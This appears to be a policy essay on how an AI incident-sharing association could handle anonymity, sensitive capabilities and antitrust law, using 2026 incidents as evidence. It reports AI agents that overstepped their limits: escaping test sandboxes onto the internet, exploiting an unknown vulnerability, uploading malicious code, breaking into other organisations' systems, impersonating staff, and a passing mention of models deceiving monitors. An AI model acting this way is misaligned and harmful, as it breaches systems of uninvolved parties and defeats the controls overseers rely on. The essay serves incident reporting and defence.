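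Leaving the date out of an alert would do little to hide which developer it came from. For example, an alert might describe a model that got onto the internet while an outside company was testing it and uploaded malicious code to a public software registry. At least four developers have had a model reach the internet from an outside tester's environment, but only Anthropic has publicly described such an upload.

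An AI association should therefore not promise members anonymity from one another. It could promise that outsiders will not see the names and that members will use what they learn only for safety, which the Forum's agreement already requires. The public version could come out a year later and group similar incidents from several companies. A separate custodian could replace company names with codes before sending cases to reviewers, though with so few developers the reviewers would often guess the company correctly.

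The better remedy is a larger pool of contributors. The aviation system can protect individual pilots partly because there are so many of them. One advantage of SAFE over the Forum is that testing companies, cloud providers and businesses that run agents could all contribute.

### What an incident gives away

An account of an AI incident can reveal what an unreleased model can do, whereas an injury count reveals almost nothing about an oil company's business. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face test ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight. A rival that read a full account would learn how that model planned, what it broke into and where it gave up. Competitors could similarly learn from Anthropic's post that an internal test model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, while an older model had continued.

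Attackers could also learn from these accounts. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Publishing the method before the software's maker had fixed the vulnerability would have let criminals exploit it too. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others to protect the organisations its models had breached.

Security researchers already report flaws to the software's maker first and publish them once a fix is available. An AI association could adapt this practice by splitting each report in two. Members would learn about the fault and the fix within days, while the custodian would keep the transcript and anything about the model's abilities. Irregular thinks companies should agree on a framework for sharing transcripts before they need one.

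Splitting the report would work well for some incidents. The useful lesson from Irregular's tests was that machines everyone thought were offline had internet access, and knowing that gives a competitor no commercial advantage. Splitting would work badly when the capability itself is dangerous, such as when a model finds a new way to deceive its monitors. Those cases may have to stay within a small group of specialists, and the public would have to trust the custodian's summary.

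### What competition law lets rivals exchange

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and swapping sensitive information can be illegal even if nobody agrees on a price. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to give companies a fairly clear idea of what was safe. Their statements on health care, which other industries also relied on, set conditions for surveys of prices and costs:

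- a third party runs the survey
- the data are more than three months old
- at least five companies contribute to each figure, and none supplies more than a quarter of it
- nobody can work out an individual company's data

The DOJ withdrew these statements in February 2023, and the FTC did the same in July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies lost the assurance that the agencies would not challenge exchanges that met the old conditions, though those exchanges did not become illegal.

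The withdrawals did not affect a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which is more relevant to AI incidents. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that, under this statement, properly designed sharing of technical threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information includes signs of an attack and defensive measures, but not prices, output, customers or business plans. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information exempts these exchanges from antitrust law, but it may soon lapse and may not cover a model that misbehaves without an attacker.

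Applied to incident reports, the rules would probably work out like this.

| What developers exchange | Antitrust risk | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in a test environment and how to fix it | Low | Send it straight to members |
| Pooled incident rates | Low if old and well mixed | Let a third party compile them and require at least five developers per figure |
| Each developer's agent hours | Higher, because they hint at the scale of its work | Show them only to the custodian |
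| Release dates, or a plan to delay a model | High | Keep them out of the scheme |

The third row makes it harder to copy IOGP, which publishes each contributor's hours by name. With six developers, one could easily account for more than a quarter of all agent hours, so even a pooled table might fail the old test. The custodian could publish rates without the hours, but readers would then find it harder to judge how much of a change was due to chance.

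This year's antitrust debate has mostly been about slowing AI development, not reporting incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" as part of his call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

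A slowdown raises an antitrust problem because an agreement among rivals to hold back products resembles an agreement to restrict output, but companies can share incident reports without holding anything back. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver for such talks. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, also thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

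An association that wanted more certainty could ask the DOJ for a business review, in which companies describe a plan and the department says whether it intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the DOJ's antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq reports that the DOJ is also considering new guidance. A favourable response would not stop a private lawsuit or bind European regulators. The incident scheme is much easier to justify to the DOJ than the slowdown, so the Forum would be wise to submit the two separately.

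### Whether developers fear each other's disasters

AI developers learned in 2026 that, like oil and chemical companies, they can be blamed for a rival's accident. After the incidents at four companies, the EU and 20 other countries jointly called for control and international oversight of frontier models, and 11 more countries had endorsed the call by late October, according to The Straits Times. None of them proposed exempting developers whose models had caused no incidents.

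The commercial fear is probably weaker for AI developers than for nuclear companies. After a nuclear accident, a government may shut other companies' reactors. After an AI incident, a customer can switch to another developer's model, perhaps the same day, so a rival's embarrassment may bring in business. In its post, Anthropic praises OpenAI for publishing its findings, then lists four ways in which its own incidents were different, including that Anthropic found them itself and that its newest model stopped. A company has little reason to draw such distinctions unless it thinks its readers will treat developers differently.

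So shared blame may lead developers to support an association, but it gives them less reason to report their own failures to it. A penalty waiver like the FAA's would help, as would a rule for collecting reports from both sides of an incident.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case where reporting by both parties to an incident seems to have worked. In October the testing company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated Epoch's staff. In November both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no regulator had required it. Neely thinks each was candid because it knew the other would publish. He admits that two reports are weak evidence and that both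 organisations had their reputations to consider.

An association could build on this by asking the developer, the tester and the victim to report separately to the custodian. If Irregular filed a report and a client did not, the custodian would know to call the client. IOGP has no such check, because the oil company reports on behalf of its contractors.

### The shared tester: would an alert have helped?

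The breaches at Irregular's clients are the best available test of whether a safety alert could have protected other developers. For this test, when the breaches were discovered matters more than when they happened.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Claude first breaks out of a test, and nobody notices |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own logs and finds its three incidents |
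| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic goes public |

Anthropic's post and OpenAI (2026) are the sources for the last two steps before publication. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta also learned about its incident from Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May and that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July.

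Irregular has not published the date of every run, so the rest is inference. An alert on 24 July would have come too late to prevent the known breaches at Google, and almost certainly those at OpenAI and Meta. Constantin dates all the shared tests to May, although Anthropic puts its earliest incident in April. SAFE's deadline would not have made anything faster, because four business days from Friday 24 July is Thursday 30 July, and Irregular had already told OpenAI by then.

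If someone had instead noticed the first breach on the day it happened, SAFE's rules would have required a report by 6 May, even if that day was 30 April. Irregular could then have disconnected its machines and warned its clients, which would probably have prevented some of the May breaches. But noticing the breach that quickly would have required monitoring that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had at the time.

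A fast alert might also have helped with one other test. On 25 July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, began a cyber evaluation with internet access deliberately enabled, but did not clearly tell the agents how they could use it. Models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of the test, and the institute stopped it on 28 July after its monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Anthropic had found a closely related problem the day before the evaluation began, and later concluded that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. If Anthropic had warned every tester that day, the institute might have rewritten its prompt, or at least stopped the test sooner. But a company that has just discovered three break-ins can hardly be expected to alert the whole industry the same day, and the institute is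 not a member of the Forum.

The private warnings also did not reach everyone who needed them. On 7 August Irregular would not say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said it had timed its own report to follow its customers' announcements. That was considerate towards its customers, but other testing companies with similar environments needed to know about the fault in July. An association should therefore admit testers as members and write into their contracts that they can send an alert without a client's permission.

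Such an alert could be as short as this: "Some test machines described as offline can reach the internet. Before the next run, try to contact an outside address from every machine, and stop if you get a reply." It doesn't identify a developer or reveal anything about a model, and a tester could act on it the same afternoon.
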